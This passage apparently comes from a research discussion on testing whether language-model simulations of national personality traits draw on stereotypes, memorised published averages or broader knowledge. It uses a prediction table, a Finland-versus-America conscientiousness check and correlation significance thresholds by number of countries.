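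4. Collect new human data after the model's training ended, preferably with newly written items, and check whether the simulation predicts them better than the published averages do.

| What the model relies on | Simulated Canadians' agreeableness | Best predictor across countries | Prediction of new human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stereotypes | Clearly above Americans' | Stereotype ratings | Poor |
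| Memory of published averages | Close to Americans' | One published dataset | No better than that dataset |
| Wider knowledge of how people answer | Close to Americans' | Measured averages from several datasets | Better than the published averages alone |

Comparing Finns with Americans is another way to check whether a model is recalling published results, because Finns score higher on conscientiousness in the BFI data but lower in Johnson's. A stereotype of Finns would not obviously produce this reversal. If the ranking of simulated Finns and Americans also reverses when the questionnaire changes, the model has probably learned the published results, although it could also be reacting to the different items.

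Such a test can work only with enough countries. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to reach about .28 with 49 countries, .81 with the six in CulturalPersonas, and .997 with the three that Chae and colleagues used.
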